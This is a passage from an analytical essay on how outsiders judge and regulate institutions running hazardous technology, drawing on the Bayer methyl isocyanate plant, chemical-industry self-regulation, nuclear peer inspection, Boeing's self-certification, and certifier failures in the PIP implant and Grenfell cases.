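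The plant then passed to Rhône-Poulenc in 1986, to Aventis in 2000 and to Bayer in 2002, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In 2008 a vessel exploded there and killed two workers. Debris hit a steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate about 70 feet away. The tank held, but the board concluded that the accident could have released the gas into the community.

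These were commercial sales, so they don't test what happens when a government replaces a failed operator. The explosion also wasn't clearly a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The board found that workers had not followed the written start-up procedure and had bypassed safety devices, and that the company had trained them poorly on a new control system. A more competent operator might well have avoided the explosion. But under every owner, a mistake in one part of the plant could have become a disaster because of what was nearby.

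There were ways to remove that danger. Claims Journal's *Safety Lapses Found in West Virginia Bayer Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009) quotes the board's chairman as saying that other companies, such as DuPont, no longer stored methyl isocyanate, and that some processes used it as soon as they made it. Bayer spent more than $25 million on reducing its stock and making other safety changes, and in January 2011 announced that it would stop making, using and storing the chemical. These changes to the plant's operations reduced a risk that had remained through three changes of owner.

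### Integrity, accountability and openness

Even where the technology is partly to blame, outsiders need to judge the people in charge of it. Under Buchanan and Keohane's integrity criterion, an institution's legitimacy is in serious question if there is a pattern of egregious disparity between its actions and its announced procedures or main goals, so a single lapse is not enough. Their example is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for humanitarian supplies. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane think the most damning charge is that the UN's oversight bodies and the Secretary-General's office did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures.

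The charge that the programme skipped its own checks is worse than the kickbacks, because any large programme may attract dishonest contractors, but without those checks it can't find them. Buchanan and Keohane infer from a failure of integrity that key people are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that the institution can't correct this.

A gap between an institution's stated and actual priorities can also appear before an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch needed for the space station, even though managers claimed that safety came first. The screensaver is weak evidence on its own, but together with skipped maintenance it would suggest that staff were really supposed to put the schedule first.

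Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as standards for an institution to meet, information for the people who judge it, and sanctions those people can impose. An institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. They say the World Bank, for example, has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They therefore require that outsiders be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who judges the institution and by what standards. This is weaker than the equal control that democratic theorists want, because it lets outsiders challenge the terms without giving them a vote.

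In West Virginia, federal law required plant owners to give the local emergency committee the information it needed for its plans, but gave the committee no authority to review their safety programmes. Residents had long campaigned for stronger oversight. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board contrasted this with Contra Costa County in California, which since 1999 has required chemical plants to submit safety plans and has inspected the plants itself. A company that accepts this kind of outside review after an accident is revising its terms of accountability, which it would not be doing if it only reported more often to the same people.

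Outsiders also need information to contest these terms, and Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently refuses to provide that information. Releasing documents that nobody can use, such as ten thousand pages of raw valve readings, doesn't avoid the presumption. The information has to be affordable and intelligible, and it has to reach people who have a reason to act on it.

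Bayer's conduct after the 2008 explosion fits the presumption well. The company claimed that most of its records contained sensitive information about transport security, which the board could not lawfully publish. The board consulted the Coast Guard and found that the claim had no basis. The president of Bayer's American crop science business later admitted to a congressional committee that the company had made the claim partly to prevent a public debate about methyl isocyanate. Congress then changed the law to forbid companies from using it this way.

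An institution can have good reasons for secrecy, so it should be able to rebut the presumption. A company with a real security concern can show the records to a cleared independent examiner. Concealment is also weaker evidence when sound institutions often do it. If lawyers advise every company to say nothing, and sound institutions therefore conceal 40% of failures and unsound ones 50%, concealment raises the 81% in the earlier example only to 84%.

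### What to ask after a failure

It matters who disclosed the failure, because a company that reports its own leak within the hour gives different evidence about itself from one whose leak a journalist uncovers. The report's accuracy matters as well as its speed. Bayer reported after the explosion that no toxic chemicals had escaped because the fire had consumed them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later confirmed that the only suitably placed air monitors had not been working, so the company had no reliable data to support this claim. During the first hour, the county's emergency director tried many times to reach Bayer's incident commander directly but could not, and eventually advised some 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

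The next question is who investigated and whether they could have reached an unwelcome conclusion. After the first West Virginia leak, OSHA found "an accident waiting to happen" at a plant it had passed nine months before. Perrow warns that investigators can always find some regulatory failure after an accident, and that only strong evidence of incompetence or collusion shows that a whole system of regulation has failed. One safeguard is to inspect similar plants that have had no accident. If they have the same faults, those faults may not distinguish the institution that failed from the others. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a related tension in how organisations learn from rare events. They need to agree on what happened and also to get it right. People may agree too easily on an explanation that suits everyone, such as the carelessness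 of an operator who has since left.

An apparent accident can be evidence of neglect if the institution had earlier warnings. The Center for Public Integrity's *Multiple safety failures identified in chemical explosion* reports that Bayer had failed to fix safety problems dating back to 2005. But in a complex system there may be a warning about almost everything. The space shuttle had more than 4,000 critical components, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place that let it fly with unresolved problems. An unheeded warning is most damaging if the institution had no sensible way of choosing which warnings to act on.

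Whether anyone faced consequences also matters. The first West Virginia leak led to a trivial fine, and Union Carbide promised to keep only as much of the toxic gas as production needed. Perrow says the company soon went back to storing it in bulk, and OSHA appears not to have noticed.

A second failure within the ten years would raise the chance that the institution is unsound from 81% to 98%. A repeat of the same failure is even stronger evidence of unsoundness, because the institution already knew about the danger. But if the failure recurs under a new operator, the technology is the more likely cause.

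### Punishing honest disclosure

Using these answers to decide whom to replace creates a problem, because institutions will anticipate it. Suppose a company's plant is worth $100 million, it has a 30% chance of being caught if it hides a leak, and the government takes the plant after any leak it learns about. Disclosure costs the company $100 million for certain, while concealment costs $30 million on average. A company that cares only about money will conceal. In general, it discloses only if

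*d* < *p* × *c*,

where *d* is the penalty for a disclosed failure, *c* the penalty for a concealed one and *p* the chance of discovery. With these figures, the government has to keep the penalty for disclosure below $30 million or get better at finding leaks. An AI company deciding whether to report what its systems have done faces the same calculation.

American aviation shows that incentives of this kind matter. According to Perrow, the Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a reporting scheme in the late 1960s that it described as non-punitive, but pilots and controllers didn't support it. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a map and messages from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through its own reporting scheme. The aviation agency tried again in 1975 with a scheme that NASA supervised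 and a private institute ran, and that gave immunity except in extreme cases. The new scheme received more than 4,000 reports a year. Independence and immunity were introduced together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The immunity also protected individuals, and a company that might lose its licence could behave differently.

Openness can make an honest group look worse even when it isn't penalized. Perrow explains that many of the chemical accidents he describes involve European firms simply because they discussed their problems more freely. American companies and trade associations mostly told him that they didn't want to discuss theirs in public. A reader who took his cases as a representative sample would wrongly conclude that European plants were more dangerous.

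Leniency towards disclosure must have limits. If a company reports that its tank may burst tonight, the government must act immediately, even if the company loses its plant as a result. It can still reduce the fine and tell the public that the company raised the alarm. Immunity is easiest to justify for near misses, where there are no victims to compensate. Leniency also makes disclosure weaker evidence that an institution is sound, because unsound institutions will start to disclose too. In the earlier example, a voluntary report lowered the chance that the institution was unsound from 81% to 70%. If every institution reports, the chance stays at 81%. This loss of information seems acceptable, since the government learns about failures it would otherwise have missed.

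### Contrition without change

An institution can also learn to respond to a failure in the expected way, by apologising, commissioning an inquiry and announcing that safety is now its first priority, without changing how it operates. If 90% of sound institutions apologise after a failure and 80% of unsound ones do, an apology lowers the chance that the institution is unsound only from 81% to 79%.

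Union Carbide's promise to store less gas was better than an apology because outsiders could have checked it. Apparently nobody did, and the company broke it. A promise therefore needs a numerical target, a deadline and an outside inspector with the power to check it. An institution that accepts all three will find it harder to pretend it has reformed. It can still choose an easy promise, such as a new training course when the real problem is the size of the tank, so the inspector should compare the promise with the cause of the accident.

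Physical changes are the easiest to verify, and they don't depend much on the company's sincerity. Bayer's plant can't leak methyl isocyanate if it no longer has any, whatever the company's motives were for giving it up. Changes in behavior are harder to judge, because managers may follow the new rules closely while the inquiry is in the news. An inspector has to come back a year or two later, when the plant is behind on its orders, and see whether the staff still stop production for a faulty valve.

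## Industry self-regulation after disasters in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

After the Bhopal leak in 1984, chemical companies promised collectively to improve through a programme called Responsible Care. It began in Canada in 1985, and in October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership. In self-regulation of this kind, an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. American nuclear utilities had set up a stricter system after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In aviation, Boeing checked its own aircraft on the government's behalf, and the government took back part of that authority after two crashes. The three arrangements differed greatly in what a company stood to lose by ignoring the rules.

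### A chemical industry code without penalties

The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careful companies had a reason to want careless ones to improve.

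Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was partly due to competition law, which often limits the penalties that firms in an industry can agree to impose on one another.

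Many economists would expect such a programme to fail in two ways. A heavily polluting company may join to hide behind the group's good name (adverse selection), then do less than it promised because nobody is checking (moral hazard). Membership also gave a company some protection after an accident, because it could cite membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Other scholars thought the programme could work without penalties. They expected executives to embarrass laggards at meetings, companies to adopt new values, and engineers to share useful techniques.

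King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

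The firms that joined polluted more, on average, than others of their size and type. In the simpler statistical models they also improved more slowly after joining. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, which were few, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. The study is therefore good evidence that members didn't improve faster than other firms, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it might well have made without joining.

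### Later studies of pollution and accidents

Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members are difficult to compare. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox on this ground and try to solve the problem with instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the pollution of the plant under study.

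The two economists give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has pressed that plant to clean up. If plants like the Louisiana one do better or worse than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, so the economists also ran statistical tests of the assumption that this doesn't happen.

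In the published paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The working paper used a smaller sample and found no reduction on average, and several versions of its analysis showed increases of 7 to 9% in a measure of air pollution. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Membership might plausibly increase pollution if inspectors and campaigners leave members alone, removing some of the pressure to improve.

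The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme was a response to the Bhopal accident, so this finding is more relevant to its purpose than the one about pollution.

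One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. This would fit King and Lenox's observation that the companies created the programme to protect their shared reputation rather than the air and water. However, most accidents in the study were far smaller than Bhopal, and a fall in small accidents is only indirect evidence about large ones.

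### Adding outside auditors

The industry replied to King and Lenox that the programme they had studied no longer existed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a modern management system had replaced the codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

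Two studies of plants between 1996 and 2010 did not find an effect from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after certification was introduced. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit, and accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed even a moderate one.

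The two studies are still evidence that the programme needed more than an outside check. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing waste without finding out whether the company produces less waste. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The emissions and accidents measured since 2005 make that hard to accept.

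### Nuclear utilities inspect one another

In 1979 part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for a new regulatory agency and for the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit organisation whose board was mainly their own chief executives.

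*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard study of the institute, describes its success as surprising. The title refers to the risk that if one company's reactor melted down, the public and the government might turn against all the utilities, however well the others ran theirs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on Rees when it looked at other hazardous industries after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. It observed that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

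The Deepwater Horizon commission also describes how the inspections worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for a year and a half or more, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. The institute paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often can't do.

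The institute then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggered a shutdown. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, the institute named only the plants with a 1.

A poor grade also cost a utility money. The utilities jointly owned a mutual company that insured their plants against damage and lost production, so each had a financial interest in the others' safety. The insurer could see the grades and charged safer plants less. It also required each utility to belong to the institute or arrange equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left.

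The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed the institute's authority. The institute kept its grades from the public, but met with the agency four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox, who contrast the institute with Responsible Care, quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

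### The Peach Bottom shutdown

In December 1984 inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The institute wrote letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. Operators at the plant had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and on 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down.

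The institute kept pressing Philadelphia Electric after the shutdown. It visited in October 1987 and found that the company had done little to hold senior managers accountable, as Three Mile Island Alert also records. When the company submitted a plan for restarting the plant, an industry panel the institute had convened condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The Deepwater Horizon commission says this established the institute's authority within the industry.

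The plant ran for more than two years after the institute's warning, though the case is often told as a triumph of peer pressure. The regulator had also known of trouble there, and in June 1984 it had proposed a $30,000 fine for violations. Peer pressure did not change the managers' behaviour while the plant was earning money, but it worked once the government had closed the plant and the company needed support to reopen it. But the government's order alone might have led only to a few dismissals in the control room. The institute directed the blame at the executives, and it had the technical standing to reject their plan.

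### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors became much safer by the measures available. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with part of the improvement but does not estimate how much.

Nobody can estimate the institute's effect very well, because every utility joined, leaving no similar American reactors outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries. Enough chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care to allow such a comparison. The institute's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the utilities' growing experience and the federal agency's inspections during the same years.

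The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence that safety improved. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as saying in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. No such accident happened in the United States in that time. If the estimate was right, a clean record had a 50% chance of occurring with no improvement at all, and even a perfect safety programme would only have doubled that chance. The fall in emergency shutdowns, like a count of near misses, is better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't separate the institute's contribution from other causes.

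The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the institute's inspections were sometimes not rigorous enough, and asked whether a body paid by the industry could be impartial. POGO quotes a senior official at the federal agency who wrote in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right in general, the threat of federal action behind the institute was weaker than Rees's description suggests, although the Peach Bottom order of the same year shows that the threat was real.

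The institute can fairly claim credit for only part of the industry's safety record. It found serious problems at Peach Bottom, helped remove the executives responsible, and kept every utility under regular inspection by people who understood reactors. Those are considerable achievements for a private body, although nobody can calculate how many accidents they prevented.

### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

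The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its work to the companies it regulates. A unit of employees on Boeing's payroll checks the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. The View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* attributes this arrangement to staffing, since the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

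A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. An airworthiness certificate, issued at the end of production, confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, one flown by Lion Air of Indonesia and the other by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The central fault was in the design of MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor gave a false reading. A unit within Boeing had carried out much of the safety assessment for the Federal Aviation Administration.

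Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act let manufacturers, including Boeing, keep their certification units but tightened the rules for them. The FAA must now approve each new member of a unit individually and review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems. The act also makes it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the unit's work.

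The FAA also took over one decision from Boeing, whether to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft of two models. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX, and it later committed to reviewing each new aircraft in person. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. Stricter final inspections would not have corrected the design flaw that led to the two 737 MAX crashes, because an aircraft can match a flawed design perfectly.

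### The door plug and the return of certification

In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. This time the fault was in manufacturing, and a final inspection is supposed to catch such faults. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says the accident led the FAA to revoke Boeing's power to declare new aircraft safe. But the FAA (2026) dates the withdrawal to 2019 for the 737 MAX and 2022 for the 787, and the agency's own dates are more reliable.

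The difference matters because, according to the agency's dates, its own inspectors were issuing the certificates when Boeing built this aircraft, and they passed it. Replacing the certifier was not enough, probably because someone who examines a finished aircraft can't see much of the work behind its panels.

The agency had also nearly returned the power too early. According to View from the Wing, it tried to do so in August 2023, until the door-plug accident ended the attempt. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had not based its plan on objective criteria. Problems with 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the agency had based its case for the 787 on only three inspections.

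The FAA then capped production of the 737 MAX, and the limit was still 38 aircraft a month in September 2025, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). The agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations (Fortune, 2025), much less than the price of one aircraft. The cap was a far heavier sanction because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could build and sell, and it would last until the agency was satisfied with the quality of the work.

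The FAA then returned airworthiness certification to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. On 20 July 2026, Boeing resumed issuing all airworthiness certificates for the two models. The agency still inspects production and says its inspectors can now spend more time on the earlier stages of assembly. The decision does not let Boeing approve the design of its new 737 models by itself.

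Alternating weeks was a sensible test, since the factory and the aircraft stayed the same while the certifier changed. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have found fewer faults in their weeks. But they knew that the agency was comparing them with its own staff, which gave them a strong reason to be thorough until the trial ended. Comparable findings also show only that the two groups were about equally good at finding faults. The agency's inspectors had passed the Alaska Airlines aircraft, so matching them is a modest standard. Repeating the comparison in a year or two, with little notice, would be better evidence of whether Boeing's inspectors have stayed strict.

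### Why some reforms had more effect

The nuclear institute combined expert inspection with consequences that a utility could not avoid, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked little more than embarrassment at a meeting. Adding auditors in 2005 gave the association better information about its members, but the two studies found no resulting change in members' emissions or accident rates. Expert inspection seems to need a penalty behind it, and the penalty usually has to come from outside the industry. Part of the reason, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), is that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

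Political opposition blocked government rules on coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency left oversight to the electricity companies, which relied on their own voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites the case as a warning against treating self-policing as a substitute for government regulation.

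The nuclear model may also be hard to copy. King and Lenox note that there were few utilities and that government regulation reduced competition between them, so a utility lost little by letting a rival's engineer see its control room. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought oil companies would be more reluctant to share information, because they compete on technology and their drilling sites differ widely. Chemical firms and AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy.

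Boeing's case also shows that reform has to cover the stage of work where the failure began. The government had expertise, legal authority and strong sanctions, but for several years it concentrated on the last step of production, while the crashes came from the design and the door-plug accident from the assembly line. The 2020 act addressed design, and closer inspection after 2024 addressed assembly. It is too early to tell from accident rates whether either has worked.

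### What each kind of account would have advised

A performance-based account would have given little reason in 1989 to take the chemical plants away from their owners, since no obvious successor could run them more safely. It would have supported numerical targets, so that everyone could tell within a few years whether Responsible Care was working. By 2013 it would have supported public limits on pollution, which the voluntary programme had apparently made worse, and given some reason to keep the parts of the programme that prevented accidents. Under a democratic-control account, the problem from the start was that the companies wrote the codes and judged their own compliance. That account would have supported a law that let the plants' neighbours, or officials answerable to them, inspect the plants and enforce limits. The federal emissions database was a step in that direction, and without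 it King and Lenox could not have found out how the members were doing.

The two accounts disagree more over the nuclear institute. Judged by results, it was a good choice in 1979. The utilities employed most of the people who could run a reactor, and replacing all the operators would have been dangerous. Secrecy may also have helped, because executives could discuss their failures without publicity. On a democratic-control account, a board of chief executives should not keep safety grades from the people who live beside the reactors. A defender of the institute could reply that the elected government supervised the industry through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but this reply is weaker because the agency did not always see the grades and instead heard from the institute about serious problems. Giving the agency every grade in confidence would have answered much of the objection without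 making executives much less candid.

Boeing had a stronger democratic claim to its authority than the chemical association, because Congress had authorised the delegation and could change its terms. After the crashes, taking back the decisions Boeing had made badly would have been justified whether private authority is judged by its results or by the public's control over it. Judged by results, the FAA should also have returned each power once Boeing had proved reliable, since it could not replace 40,000 engineers. Judging by control would also require asking whether the FAA could really overrule Boeing when it depended so much on the company's knowledge.

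Neither Congress nor the FAA was accountable to most of the people who flew on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. Their own governments could give them some protection, because the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX fly again applied only to American airlines and aircraft registered in the United States. Aviation authorities elsewhere had to decide for themselves and could keep the aircraft grounded. This control is weaker in practice than in law, because a country with few aircraft engineers may have little choice but to trust the American findings.

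## Standards bodies and certifiers

State inspectors examine aircraft, but not most of what people buy. Instead, a private committee writes a standard for a product, the manufacturer pays a private certifier to confirm that the product meets it, and buyers trust the certificate. People hurt by a mistake the committee or certifier makes have usually never heard of either.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

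A technical standard is not binding on its own, but legislators can give it legal effect, as the EU did when it let makers of heaters and other goods show safety by following one. Under the EU's more specific product laws, the European Commission asks a private standards organisation to write a "harmonised standard" and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as lawful unless they have evidence against it.

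In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, in a dispute over crushed rock that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. In 2024, it held that the public interest required the European Commission to disclose several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which standards bodies had been selling.

Buyers can also make a standard binding. If every public hospital in a country buys only certified beds, a manufacturer can legally make uncertified ones but will sell very few. Insurers, retailers and software platforms have similar power over anyone who can't reach customers without them. Because no legislature has to act, elected politicians may know nothing about the standard until it fails.

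### Who pays the certifier

A manufacturer normally chooses its certifier and pays the fee, so it can switch to another if the certifier is strict. The people the certificate is meant to protect pay nothing and have no say.

Let *F* be the profit a certifier expects from keeping a client, *q* the chance that a bad certificate comes to light, and *L* what the certifier loses if it does. A certifier that cares only about money will approve a bad product if

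*F* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose a client is worth €10,000 a year to a certifier, or €100,000 over ten years, and leniency has a 1% chance of being exposed. The certifier then gains from leniency unless exposure would cost it more than €10 million. A government can make exposure more likely with surprise inspections, increase the penalty through damages or the loss of a licence, or stop the client from choosing and paying the certifier.

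The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a combination of these measures in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the source of payment alone.

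### Breast implants and the certifier that checked the paperwork

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands. French state inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The company collapsed, and a court later sent its founder to prison.

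EU law required a "notified body", a certifier approved by a member state, to check PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. They never tested an implant or examined the business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

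PIP had no money left to pay damages, so women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to decide whether a certifier that broke this duty owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, although in 2020 it accepted in another case that a certifier could be liable to patients. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

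TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check documents. Both points have some force, since PIP committed the fraud and the law did not expressly require more of the certifier. But if the certifier only checked documents, its certificate gave patients almost no protection against a dishonest manufacturer.

The EU's medical device regulation of 2017, which began to apply in 2021, kept private certifiers but controlled them more closely. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a certifier before its own government approves it. A separate expert panel can review the clinical evidence for the riskiest implants. When a government withdraws a certifier's status, properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities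 find no safety problem and another certifier takes responsibility for the devices.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier, so the reform raises *q* and *L* but does little about *F*. A performance-based account explains this outcome best. No public agency had enough specialists to assess every device on the European market, and even the reform was slow. So few certifiers qualified under the new rules that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices, because it feared hospitals would run short. A democratic-control account explains the closer public supervision, but patients gained no say in who certifies an implant.

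### Grenfell Tower and the privatised laboratory

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. It spread up the tower's exterior through combustible cladding and insulation that had come with reassuring test reports and certificates. The public inquiry's final report in 2024 blamed "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers, as quoted in Construction Enquirer's *Grenfell Inquiry calls for uber construction regulator*.

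The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also criticised the bodies that should have caught the manufacturers' misconduct. The Building Research Establishment, a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, tested cladding systems for manufacturers. The Inquiry found that it lacked scientific rigour and wanted to accommodate existing customers at the expense of public safety. In 2014 the insulation maker Celotex passed a large fire test there with the help of fire-resistant boards, which the test report did not mention. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier founded by the government, issued a misleading certificate for the panels later used on the tower. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had withheld bad test results, and the Board did not press for them. The Inquiry thought the Board had failed to reconcile its need for customers with its duty to be rigorous. The United Kingdom Accreditation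 Service, which checks the certifiers, had relied too much on their candour.

The manufacturers concealed information, and the certifiers were mostly incompetent or too eager to please. The Grenfell Inquiry also blamed the way the work was divided. Local councils and commercial inspectors both approved building work, trading standards officers enforced product law, and commercial firms ran the tests. Construction Enquirer reports that the Inquiry called this fragmentation "a recipe for inefficiency and an obstacle to effective regulation". The Inquiry proposed a single construction regulator that would take over all these functions, including certification. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification* describes this as total state intervention.

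The government accepted most of the plan but refused to let the regulator test and certify products. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), this would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator". An agency that has certified a panel may be slow to admit that the panel is dangerous. The government has instead proposed requiring private certifiers to hold a licence from the national regulator and follow a statutory code, and letting the regulator oversee the whole certification process. Certifiers would still depend on manufacturers' fees, which was the conflict of interest that worried the Inquiry.

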